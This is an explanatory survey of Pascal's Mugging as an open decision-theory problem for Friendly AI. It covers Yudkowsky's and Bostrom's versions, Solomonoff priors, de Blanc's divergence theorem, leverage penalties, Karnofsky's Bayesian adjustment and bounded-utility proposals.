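# Pascal's Mugging as an open problem in Friendly AI

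## What is Pascal's Mugging, and how did it come to be discussed as a Friendly AI problem?

Pascal's Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory about very small probabilities of very large payoffs. A stranger asks for a little money and promises a reward, or threatens a harm, that is enormous but finite. The stranger is almost certainly lying but can name any stakes, and if the stakes are large enough, the standard theory of rational choice favours paying. Most people find that absurd, but it is hard to say which part of the theory is wrong.

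Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He was a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) retold the problem as a three-page dialogue, also titled *Pascal's mugging*, in the journal *Analysis*. The name plays on Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. Yudkowsky's own concern was Friendly AI, his term for a very capable artificial intelligence whose goals make it good for people to have around.

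### Expected utility and priors

Decision theorists use "utility" for a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent who is choosing. To calculate an act's expected utility, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose a raffle ticket costs 1 unit of utility and carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of a prize worth 150. Its expected utility is 0.01 × 150 − 1 = 0.5, so an agent that maximises expected utility buys it. A ticket at the same price with a one-in-a-million chance of 1.5 million units also has an expected utility of 0.5, because only the product of probability and utility matters. The rule has no threshold below which a probability is ignored, so unless the utility function has an upper limit, a big enough prize can make up for any odds.

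A prior is the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis before counting the evidence. Evidence shifts it by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Whoever builds an AI from scratch has to choose its priors, and the best-known idealised method is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe it as a problem in which an agent sees one bit from its environment each turn and has to predict the bits that follow. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing those bits, and simpler programs have higher priors.

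The weighting penalizes complexity. Each extra bit needed to specify a hypothesis halves its prior, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts with a factor of 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), where he points out that ordinary evidence can overcome a penalty this large. Someone who flips a coin twenty times and writes down the results will believe in a sequence they would have given odds of a million to one against, because what they saw was more than a million times likelier if that sequence came up than if it did not.

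The penalty depends on the program's length but not on its running time or memory use, and Yudkowsky based the mugging on that omission.

### The five-dollar threat

In the 2007 version a stranger says, in effect: give me five dollars, or I will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (The Matrix is the simulated world of the 1999 film.)

The arrows in the mugger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, are Donald Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat that operation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. Nobody could write that number out, because it has far more digits than the known universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰). The fourth arrow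 repeats the three-arrow operation, which makes the mugger's number far larger still.

The problem arises because a short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, despite its size. Yudkowsky grants that the mugger's story is more complex than the English sentence suggests. A full specification has to include an outer world with room for arbitrarily large simulations, and a mugger in continuing contact with someone there. If that takes 1,000 bits, the prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by 10⁻³⁰¹ makes no meaningful difference. Yudkowsky's own illustration is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long and then a 1; multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that number still gives roughly 3↑↑↑↑3. A mugger who meets resistance can add another arrow, which adds only a few bits, so the prior falls by a modest factor while the number of lives grows incomparably more.

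Yudkowsky thought Pascal's original wager was much easier to answer. For every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who punishes it, including a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. Since all the payoffs are supposedly infinite, and infinities look alike, it is easy to argue that they cancel. Finite payoffs don't cancel as easily. The agent may well consider the possibility that paying will cause the deaths, but unless the two probabilities match exactly, the difference is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 and settles the decision. One reader of *Pascal's Mugging* asked why refusing should make the deaths any more likely than paying would. Another answered that people keep their word more often than they would by chance. That seems right, at least as a reason to doubt that the probabilities match exactly.

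Yudkowsky expected that he or his readers, being human, would laugh and plan around the obvious explanation, that the mugger is a philosopher trying to make some quick money. He worried about an AI that runs some bounded approximation of Solomonoff induction and calculates the probabilities rather than dismissing them as "small". Such an AI would not look over its own code, find the answer silly and correct it, because it consists only of that code. If someone tried the mugging on it as a joke, the possible 3↑↑↑↑3 lives would outweigh everything on Earth in its calculations. It could also generate hypotheses about vast stakes without a mugger.

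The case also raised a problem for Yudkowsky's own account of good reasoning. If Solomonoff induction was the standard of correct inference, he needed to explain by what standard he judged its answer wrong. He considered an instinct against arguments that anyone could make, a dislike of plans that lose in the most likely case, and a habit of ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. He also considered a penalty on hypotheses that need a great deal of computation, and called it a hack. It would stop the mugger, but it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computation. He had discussed a variant of the problem with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006 without reaching a satisfactory answer. He ended by asking any analytic philosophers among his readers how a mind that follows Occam's razor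 could avoid being "dominated by tiny probabilities of vast utilities".

### Bostrom's dialogue

Bostrom, who credits Yudkowsky with the name in a footnote, dropped the simulations and the arrow notation. In his version, a mugger stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers to pay Pascal double the wallet's value tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger offers ten times the value. When asked how likely the mugger is to keep his promise, Pascal says perhaps one in a thousand, and the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value.

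Pascal has a good reply to this. The wallet holds 10 livres. There may be a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting 100 livres tomorrow, but the chance of getting 20,000 is much lower, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much money. Bigger promises don't help the mugger as long as Pascal's credence drops faster than the promise grows.

So the mugger makes a different kind of promise. He claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers to grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the probability of such powers at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). The mugger then asks for the probability that he has the powers *and* will use them to deliver on any promise he makes that night, and Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Pascal loses here because he has assigned a fixed probability to a claim that covers every possible offer, so his credence can no longer shrink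 as the offer grows.

Pascal has already agreed that his utility function is unbounded, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and that he rejects both risk aversion and discounting later benefits. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, which the mugger calls 1 util. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would also have an expected value of 1 util, making the trade fair. The mugger instead offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which have an expected value of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 utils. Subtracting the 1 util in the wallet leaves Pascal a gain of 99, or "nearly 100". Pascal admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics. He mentions doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that the powers on offer are finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

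In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky objects that a quintillion days (10¹⁸, the same figure as 1,000 quadrillion) is far too few to show the problem he meant, because he would readily give a random person a probability below 10⁻¹⁸ of being a "Matrix Lord". Under a complexity penalty, about 60 bits are enough to make the probability that low. Even a promise of a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰) might be too small, since 332 bits bring a prior down to roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and a full description of the mugger's universe and state of mind could plausibly run longer than that. A googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol, is large enough, because complexity alone could offset it only if the story took something like a googol bits to write down, and it plainly doesn't. The stakes therefore have to grow at least double-exponentially to outgrow the penalty.

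The complaint is fair about the figures, but the dialogue's argument doesn't depend on them. Pascal's credence applied to any promise, so Bostrom's mugger could have offered a googolplex of happy days and made the expected payoff even larger. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky locate the fault in different places. Bostrom's Pascal gets into difficulty because of a credence he states, and a reader may suspect that he should have stated a lower one. Yudkowsky's agent gets its credence from the prior it was built with. *Pascal’s Muggle* argues that the mugger is a symptom of a worse problem for that agent, which is that the sums defining its expected utilities do not converge.

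A toy example with one hypothesis of each length *n*, weighted 2⁻ⁿ, shows why. If the agent only wants to predict its next observation, each hypothesis contributes at most its weight, because a predicted probability cannot exceed 1, so the sum converges. If the stakes under hypothesis *n* are instead 3ⁿ, the terms are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, and the sum grows without bound. With stakes that grow like 3↑↑*n*, it grows far faster. An agent facing either kind of stakes has no well-defined expected utility to maximise, even if it never meets a mugger.

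By 2013, Yudkowsky also objected that people were using "Pascal's Mugging" for the uneasy feeling that a high-stakes charity appeal can produce, whether or not the probability was small. He wrote that this was enough to make him regret inventing the term. In his view, stakes no larger than the visible universe do not raise the problem.

### Muehlhauser's list and the missing entry

Around the time readers were discussing Pascal's Mugging on LessWrong, the site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, the Singularity Institute was trying to list the unsolved problems in Friendly AI. *Open Problems*, a post on the site, explains that people who could work on Friendly AI often had no clear picture of these problems, and that stating them publicly might draw such people in, much as Hilbert's 23 problems had guided mathematicians.

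Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined the Institute as an intern in April 2011, posted a draft list of problems that December and then a finished version, *So You Want to Save the World*. He called it a "first step" document and wrote it for researchers who already thought the arrival of superhuman AI was important and wanted to know what to work on. It divides the problems into "Safe AI Architectures" (how to build a system that can be confined or can hold safe goals), "Safe AI Goals" (what those goals should be), and "Strategy" (forecasting, funding, arms races and relations with governments).

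Two entries under architectures are closely related to the mugging. In the first, Muehlhauser asks whether a transparent, "rationally shaped" AI is the only potentially safe kind. Steve Omohundro uses that phrase for a system with beliefs, a utility function and a drive to maximise expected utility. The design is attractive because it is hard to predict what an AI without a utility function will do, but it is also the design on which the mugger's argument works. The second entry asks how an agent can choose an ideal prior. Muehlhauser suggests that Solomonoff induction may be the best formalisation of inference so far, but he wants a stronger version that could consider even hypercomputers and time machines, which would presumably give a mugger more possibilities to invoke.

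Neither version of the list on LessWrong has an entry for Pascal's Mugging. A commenter on the December draft asked, "What about The Lifespan Dilemma and Pascal's Mugging?" (the Lifespan Dilemma is a related puzzle about trading away one's odds of survival for ever longer life). The commenter quoted Yudkowsky's closing question from 2007 and added that, until somebody answered it, a rational agent might have a nearly infinite incentive to devote everything it had to escaping the universe or similar stunts. One reply was that only agents with unbounded utility functions have this problem. Another was that it probably didn't matter in practice, since the many narrow AI systems already built worked fine. The second reply is weak because the worry concerns agents that do something like summing utilities over every computable universe, which a chess program does not do.

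The finished post does cite "Bostrom (2009)", which could mislead a reader who knows the dialogue, but the citations concern value in an infinite universe and decisions under moral uncertainty, not the mugger. Muehlhauser also said he would keep an updated copy of the list on his own site. That copy has not been found, so it is unclear whether a later revision filled the gap.

Little can be concluded from the omission. In his 2012 *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, Muehlhauser conceded that the list mapped only broad categories of questions and did not explain the technical agenda, parts of which he thought the Institute should keep secret. His sample problems there included improved versions of Solomonoff induction, but again not the mugging. *Questions for a Friendly AI FAQ*, a post collecting questions for a planned guide, lists nine open problems, which also include the ideal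 prior but not the mugging. A commenter on that post called the failure of utilities to converge under the Solomonoff prior "an important open problem" and asked whether the entry on priors was meant to include it, which it quite possibly was.

Yudkowsky clearly considered the problem part of Friendly AI. *Pascal's Muggle* ends with his best idea for a prior that an AI could use, which supplements the complexity penalty with a leverage penalty that assigns a lower prior to claims that one can affect very many people. He called the proposal weak even by his own standards and described the matter as "a semi-open FAI problem", then changed the wording to "wide-open". In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he says his next task is to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook.

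MIRI's 2014 technical agenda does not mention Pascal's Mugging by name. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems on which they thought researchers could make immediate progress and few were already working, and sorted them into six topics, from decision theory to the specification of values. They come closest to the mugging when they ask what should count as a simplicity prior for an agent that is part of the world it is trying to model. They start from Solomonoff's problem, in which an agent is scored only on its predictions, so the sums converge.

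## Can the agent's beliefs be repaired so that the mugger fails?

If the agent gave the mugger's story a low enough probability, it could refuse the mugger without changing its utility function or decision rule. A complexity penalty that weights hypotheses by 2⁻ⁿ doesn't lower the probability enough, since even stakes of 3ⁿ make the agent's expected-utility sum diverge. A designer could steepen the weights to 4⁻ⁿ, but the sum would then diverge for stakes of 5ⁿ.

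### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that no steepening of this kind is enough. His agent faces an unknown environment that takes in a natural number and returns another. It has tried finitely many inputs, and it has a utility for every possible output. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far, and each has a probability above zero.
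- The probabilities have a computable floor. Given the number of any program on a standard list, a fixed procedure returns a positive value no greater than the probability of the corresponding hypothesis. A complexity penalty has such a floor, however steep the designer makes it, provided the rule is computable.
- The utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value never drops below some unbounded computable function.

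Under these assumptions the expected utility of every untried input is undefined.

The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure the most that a halting program of a given size can produce. For an untried input *k*, let B(*x*) be the largest output that any of the first *x* programs gives on *k*. No computable function F can stay above B, because some program looks up its own position *p* on the list and outputs F(*p*), which makes B(*p*) at least F(*p*). De Blanc then turns each record-setting program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis reproduces everything the agent has already seen, but for an untried input it runs the record-setting program and searches for an output whose utility is at least as large as the record.

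The utilities under these hypotheses therefore grow as fast as B. The probabilities can't shrink faster than their computable lower bound, and B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often. Each time it does, utility times probability is at least 1 in absolute value, so the expected utility sum can't converge.

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. He found that if utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of any policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, the expected utility is always undefined. But he assumed that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which he compared to caring about one's perception of family and friends rather than about them. His result therefore doesn't directly cover Yudkowsky's AI, which is supposed to care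 about people in simulations it will never observe. De Blanc thought the argument might extend to some such cases but didn't prove it.

He also suggested that the agent could consider fewer hypotheses, have an uncomputable utility function, or have a bounded one, which he thought might be the simplest choice. Bounding changes the agent's utilities rather than its beliefs, but some later work requires a similar condition. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with a Solomonoff-style prior, and requires utility to be continuous, meaning roughly that events far enough into the future make little difference. Without that condition, there may be no best policy. In one example, the agent should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step.

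### Do opposite possibilities cancel?

An agent could keep its prior if the chance that paying saves 3↑↑↑3 people were offset by the chance that it kills as many, but Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that the two chances would have to match exactly. If the agent puts the good outcome at one in a googol and the bad one at one in a googol plus one, the difference is about 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is still enormous when multiplied by 3↑↑↑3. *Pascal's Muggle* adds that equal priors wouldn't be enough. The mugger's statement that he will "save" people would also have to be equally likely from a saviour and from a killer, to about as many decimal places as 3↑↑↑3 has digits, and nothing in probability theory requires this.

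*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) defends a subtler version. It continues Bostrom's dialogue and first lets Pascal try a steeper prior. He puts the chance of receiving *x* promised days of bliss at one in 10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000), so that no single promise is worth his wallet. He also guesses that the mugger will promise *x* days with probability 1/2ˣ. The mugger then introduces a Boss, who will have 2ˣ colleagues make the same promise. The powers of two cancel, so the terms in the expected value level off near one in a million instead of shrinking, and their sum diverges. Multiplying the sum by a tiny credence in the Boss still leaves it infinite. Pascal can put 2ˣ into his own denominator, but only because he wants to keep his wallet.

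A stranger then points out that someone else in the alley might reward Pascal for *refusing*. Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger has drawn attention to one remote possibility and not mentioned the opposite one. Pascal may disregard the offer if he can match it with an equally probable and equally valuable reward for refusing. This doesn't justify ignoring small risks in general. The slight chance that a car journey worsens the climate still counts, because not driving doesn't carry the same risk. They add that someone with the powers the mugger claims would hardly need a wallet, so his asking for one is evidence that he lacks them.

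This seems like sensible advice for a person who has no idea which remote possibilities are likelier. It is less useful to an agent that calculates, because its numbers probably won't match. Pairing is also unreliable once the sums diverge. If two identical series, 2, 4, 8 and so on, are paired with the second shifted along by one place, every term in the first is at least twice the one opposite it. The point about the wallet is good, but it lowers the probability by only a modest factor, and the agent needs a factor comparable to 3↑↑↑3.

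### The leverage penalty

The agent can resist the mugger only if its prior probability for the mugger's claim falls as fast as the stakes rise. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that it should, because few people can be in a position to decide what happens to very many others.

*Pascal's Muggle* presents the argument as a counting argument. Suppose each person's fate is settled on at most 10 occasions, with at most 10 people responsible on each. Then a population of M people contains at most 100 × M cases of one person deciding another's fate. Anyone who decides the fates of N people accounts for N of those cases, so there can be at most 100 × M/N such deciders. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100/N chance of being one. Multiplying that chance by N lives gives at most 100 expected lives, however large N is.

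*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also proposes a prior that falls linearly with the promised payoff, to bound the agent's losses. De Blanc's theorem does not apply to priors of this kind because they have no computable positive lower bound. No program can calculate an upper bound on the stakes for every hypothesis on the list, so none can calculate a positive lower bound for probabilities that shrink as the stakes grow.

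One worry is that the penalty would also rule out believing that anything people do matters much. Yudkowsky tested this by supposing, very loosely, that the reachable galaxies could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that this future depends on the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived. If each fate can be settled on up to 10 occasions, the prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10¹¹ × 10/10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁸.

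About 226 bits of evidence can overcome a prior probability of roughly 10⁻⁶⁸, since 2²²⁶ is roughly 10⁶⁸. Yudkowsky estimates that a person's eyes send the brain around a megabit per second. If experiences like looking around a room on Earth are as rare in the universe as they appear to be, a glance provides enough evidence. An agent needs only about 23 more bits to believe it is one of perhaps 10,000 people who make a major contribution to saving that future. So under the penalty, an agent can still believe it occupies an unusual position if its evidence is equally distinctive.

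### Pascal's Muggle

When the numbers are large enough, even very strong evidence can't persuade the agent. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives and, when refused, tears open the sky to show his power. The agent still refuses, because it initially gave his claim a probability of one in a googolplex. Overcoming that would take on the order of a googol bits of evidence, more than a human brain could take in. Yudkowsky calls this agent a Muggle, after the people without magic in Harry Potter.

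The agent's next mistake is worse because it involves ordinary science. A colleague finds simple equations for dark energy that fit all the telescope data. If the equations are right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, which would give people alive today enormous leverage. The agent therefore concludes that the equations must be false, whatever the data show.

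A partial reply is that the agent can pay the mugger without believing him. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. The probability that he is honest rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to about 10⁹/3↑↑↑3, and multiplying by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives about a billion expected lives for five dollars. The result would be the same if the mugger had said 3↑↑↑4, so the offer's value now depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number he picked.

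Yudkowsky found this better than the Muggle's response but suspiciously clever, because the agent hands over the money while almost certain that doing so achieves nothing. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* later defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but similarly concedes that credences that shrink as the promises grow can still lead an agent to take some long shots.

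The leverage penalty is also not enough on its own. Without any evidence, a 1/3↑↑↑3 chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives gives the agent one expected life for five dollars, and it might bargain the price down to a penny. Worse, a 1/N chance of saving N lives adds one expected life for every N, so the sum over all possible promises is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore keeps the complexity penalty as well. In a toy case with one hypothesis of each length *n*, the leverage penalty cancels the stakes and leaves only the complexity penalty of 2⁻ⁿ, and these terms add up to 1.

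Such a prior may not correspond to anything in the world. A penalty on probability is a claim about what is likely to be true, and its convenience isn't evidence for it. Yudkowsky's best suggestion for what the prior might correspond to was a multiverse in which simpler universes have more "magical reality fluid", and each universe divides its share among everything it contains. He chose the silly name to show that he was confused about the concept.

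Yudkowsky's last addition lets the agent revise its prior after seeing evidence that the prior made very unlikely. Suppose the agent gave a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then saw evidence favouring it by 10¹⁰ to one. Mechanical updating would leave the claim at 10⁻⁹⁰. He thinks the agent should instead ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks or the original figure was wrong, since a well-calibrated reasoner shouldn't meet such a surprise "until they are ten billion days old".

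The mugger can answer that if seeing the sky open would persuade the agent, then the agent must already give the story a probability that isn't absurdly small, and multiplying that probability by 3↑↑↑3 still gives an enormous number. Yudkowsky replies that the agent can't work out everything its beliefs imply. Someone might give a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then raise that to 90% after seeing a lemma that makes it obvious. Seeing the sky open could likewise show the agent an error in its prior, but the mugger has to actually open the sky, not just ask the agent to imagine it. Yudkowsky admits that this part is underspecified.

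### The 2017 dispute

A critic on LessWrong objected to that reply in December 2017, arguing that an agent can't appeal to limited computing power once it has imagined the torn sky and worked out what it would then believe. If seeing the torn sky would raise the probability that the mugger is honest to one in 1,000, and the chance of ever seeing it is around 10⁻¹², then the agent should already assign his honesty a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, which is far above 1/3↑↑↑3.

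The critic also doubted that anyone holds the leverage prior. Suppose that after tearing the sky the mugger adds that, if he is telling the truth about the lives, some unlikely but checkable claim is also true. Most people would then consider betting on that claim at good enough odds, but someone who still put the probability that the mugger is honest near 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 would have no reason to. I find it hard to see how a defender of the prior could answer this. The critic concluded that people refuse the mugger because their utilities are bounded.

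In the second, more technical argument, there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent, and a Matrix Lord approaches exactly one and kills the rest if that copy refuses. If the agent is choosing a policy for all its copies at once, it doesn't matter how unlikely any given copy is to be the one approached, so the leverage penalty doesn't apply. A reader pointed out that ordinary fraudsters will approach a great many of the copies too, so the cost of a policy of paying also grows in proportion to 3↑↑↑3. The critic agreed that this looked right. But it only justifies refusing the mugger in the alley, not one who tears open the sky, because few fraudsters can do that.

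A reply posted two days later dropped the penalty and defended the same behaviour by appeal to incentives. It favoured refusing the bare claim and paying once the sky opened, while giving the claim far more than a one-in-a-googolplex chance throughout. It argued that paying for unsupported claims invites more of them, just as robbers carry guns because people pay robbers who have guns, and would carry bananas if that worked instead. Anyone who can tear open the sky, however, has already gone to more trouble than five dollars is worth.

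That is a good reason for a person to refuse, but it doesn't repair the expected-utility calculation. One commenter objected that attracting fraudsters does harm only in the ordinary world, and that without a leverage penalty, a tiny chance that a googolplex of lives are at stake outweighs all of that harm. The writer answered partly that the choice is correlated with those of agents in other worlds, where the stakes are just as vast, and partly that the probability of a genuine mugger without evidence really is that low, which more or less brings the penalty back.

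### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, encountered the problem in charities whose estimated benefits were huge but poorly supported. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) argues that such estimates must be combined with a prior about how much good an action usually does. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate did something similar at the time. It in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the average rating of 3.66 stars, so one five-star review would raise a beer only to about 3.78, while a hundred would raise it to about 4.88.

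For the mugger, Karnofsky uses a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where the unit is the typical spread in the value of one's actions. Someone estimates that paying is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X too. Bayes's rule weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, so the prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/X². The adjusted value is

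(X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (1 + X²).

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. Above X = 1, the adjusted value falls as the estimate grows. In a follow-up, GiveWell considered a second, independent estimate that is equally rough and gives the same figure. Combining the two reduces the error to X/√2 and makes the adjusted value 2X/(X² + 2). For large claims, the second estimate therefore roughly doubles the adjusted value, which remains very small.

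The result depends on the assumption that the error grows with the claim. If the error's standard deviation stayed at 1, the adjusted value would be X/2, and bigger promises would count for more. The assumption is reasonable for a stranger's unsupported figure, but it doesn't follow from Bayes's rule.

Karnofsky's formula depends even more on the thin tails of the normal distribution, which gives a value 10 standard deviations above the mean a probability below 10⁻²³, and one 100 above a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. This is much harsher than a leverage penalty. If the chance of an action's value exceeding *x* instead falls only as 1/*x*, then with the same rough estimate the adjusted value rises roughly with the logarithm of X rather than shrinking towards zero, and the logarithm of 3↑↑↑3 is still a tower of trillions of threes. A complexity penalty produces even fatter tails, because numbers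 like 3↑↑↑3 have such short descriptions. Karnofsky's formula therefore works for an agent whose prior already makes astronomical stakes extremely unlikely, but Yudkowsky's problem was how to justify giving an AI such a prior.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tried a version with fat tails. He wanted an agent that would pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, even for astronomically large N, but would refuse a stranger who merely claimed to offer one. His agent combines several models of the same choice and gives less weight to the more uncertain ones, so a wild guess about the mugger barely changes its general view that giving money to strangers rarely does much good. But according to a note added to the piece, Karnofsky used medians because extremely fat tails produced unrealistically high means. He thought the same qualitative points held for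 means, but he had not built a model that gave realistic ones. The difference matters because expected utility is a mean, and the remote, enormous outcomes on which the mugger relies barely affect a median.

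## Can the agent cap its utilities or ignore tiny probabilities?

Two other repairs leave the agent's beliefs unchanged. A designer can cap how much any outcome is worth to the agent, or have the agent treat probabilities below some threshold as zero when it makes decisions.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger a one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance of delivering whatever he promises. Suppose nothing can be worth more than a million utils to Pascal. The best possible offer is then worth 10⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰ utils, so he keeps his wallet, which is worth 1 util. He would pay at most about a billionth of a livre, and the mugger can't raise that amount by promising more. Bounded utilities also make the expected-utility sums converge, so de Blanc's theorem doesn't apply.

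The effect of a ceiling on utility depends on how the designer imposes it. In the simplest version, described by the essayist Gwern, the agent counts any value above the ceiling as zero. With a ceiling of 20 billion, it would take an offer of 19 billion seriously and ignore one of 21 billion. A better design lets utility rise ever more slowly towards the ceiling without reaching it. This changes the agent's choices between gambles but not its ranking of guaranteed outcomes, so it would still rather cure 1,000,001 people of cancer than cure 1,000,000 and receive a dollar.

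The agent's utilities need a floor as well as a cap, because muggers can make threats. Gamblers who follow the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, never stake more than a fraction *p* of their money on a bet they have a probability *p* of winning, however large the prize. But the logarithm has no floor. A mugger could threaten to take all but a googolplexth of a gambler's wealth unless the gambler hands over 90% of it. Handing over the 90% lowers the base-10 logarithm of the gambler's wealth by 1. If the gambler gives the threat a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real, refusing carries an expected loss of about 10¹⁰⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁸⁸, so the gambler pays.

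### Is there an independent reason for a bound?

A bound would be more convincing if there were some reason for it besides the mugger. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong post from 2025, appeals to a betting argument by the philosopher Vann McGee. A simplified version uses a fair coin, flipped until it lands heads:

- Bet 1 costs the agent 1 util if the first head comes on flip 1 and pays 3 if it comes on flip 2. Its expected value is −1/2 + 3/4 = 1/4.
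- Bet 2 costs 4 if the first head comes on flip 2 and pays 9 if it comes on flip 3, for an expected value of 1/8.
- Bet 3 costs 10 if the first head comes on flip 3 and pays 21 if it comes on flip 4, for an expected value of 1/16.

The series continues in the same way. Each bet is favourable, but an agent that accepts them all loses 1 util no matter when the first head appears. If it appears on flip 3, for example, the agent wins 9 utils on bet 2 and loses 10 on bet 3. The stakes more than double each time, so eventually nobody could offer the next bet to an agent with bounded utilities.

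No real agent can accept infinitely many bets, and if it stops after any finite number, it has some chance of a large win. One commenter compared the argument to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − ..., which can seem to add up to plus or minus infinity depending on how one groups the terms. Mathematicians conclude that some series don't converge, not that there must be a largest integer. McGee held that rationality shouldn't depend on having only finitely many choices to make. That is a reasonable ideal, but it hardly compels anyone to bound their utilities.

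Another argument for bounded utilities comes from axioms, the conditions that decision theorists expect rational preferences to satisfy. Petra Kosonen points out in her Oxford thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), that standard axioms for expected utility imply bounded utilities. *Utility need not be bounded* replies that a theory can exclude the troublesome infinite gambles from the start, without mentioning utility. Anyone who prefers the standard axioms because they imply a bound then needs some other reason to believe in one, or the argument is circular.

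*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* relies partly on introspection. Its author tries to imagine ever better utopias and finds that the improvements seem to approach a limit. Somebody who cared only about the number of paper clips would never have that experience, because each additional paper clip would be worth as much as the last. The author acknowledges that this is evidence about one person's values.

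### What the ceiling costs

A ceiling on utility stops the mugger only if it is below *c*/*p*, where *c* is the utility the agent loses by paying and *p* is the probability that the mugger keeps his promise. For Pascal, that means fewer than 10¹⁶ happy days. If other people's happy days also count towards the total, the limit is about 340 billion lives of 80 years each, roughly three times the number of people who have ever lived. An agent with a ceiling that low would place little value on most of the future that Yudkowsky hoped Friendly AI would protect.

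A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objected that a utility ceiling at some practical figure looks insensitive to scale, while one high enough to need up-arrow notation makes no practical difference. The author replied that the bound was far above any hopes for humanity, but not wildly far above them. Such a bound could leave Bostrom's Pascal vulnerable to the mugging, since his credence is fairly high. It would work better for Yudkowsky's AI, because if the complexity penalty gives the mugger's story a probability of 10⁻³⁰¹, the offer is worthless even with a ceiling of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life.

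The agent will still make strange choices near the ceiling. Suppose the utility of *n* good lives is 1 − 1/*n*², and the utility of none is 0. Ten good lives for certain have a utility of 0.99. A 90% chance of 3↑↑↑3 good lives, with a 10% chance of none, has an expected utility of about 0.9, so the agent chooses the ten lives. The designer can stretch the curve so that this happens at ten trillion lives instead of ten, but the agent will still make some version of this choice.

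Kosonen describes several related problems. Suppose a coin flip creates a huge number of happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. Changing the gamble so that heads creates vastly more happy lives and tails gives two people headaches can make it worse, because the extra lives add almost nothing near the ceiling. An agent that doesn't know how well human history has gone may also prefer a small chance of creating a few happy lives in a world with a mediocre past to a large chance of creating many in a world with a great past, where the total is already near the ceiling. An agent could avoid this by applying the bound only to the difference its own action makes, but a LessWrong writer who liked that idea worried that it would make the agent's preferences circular.

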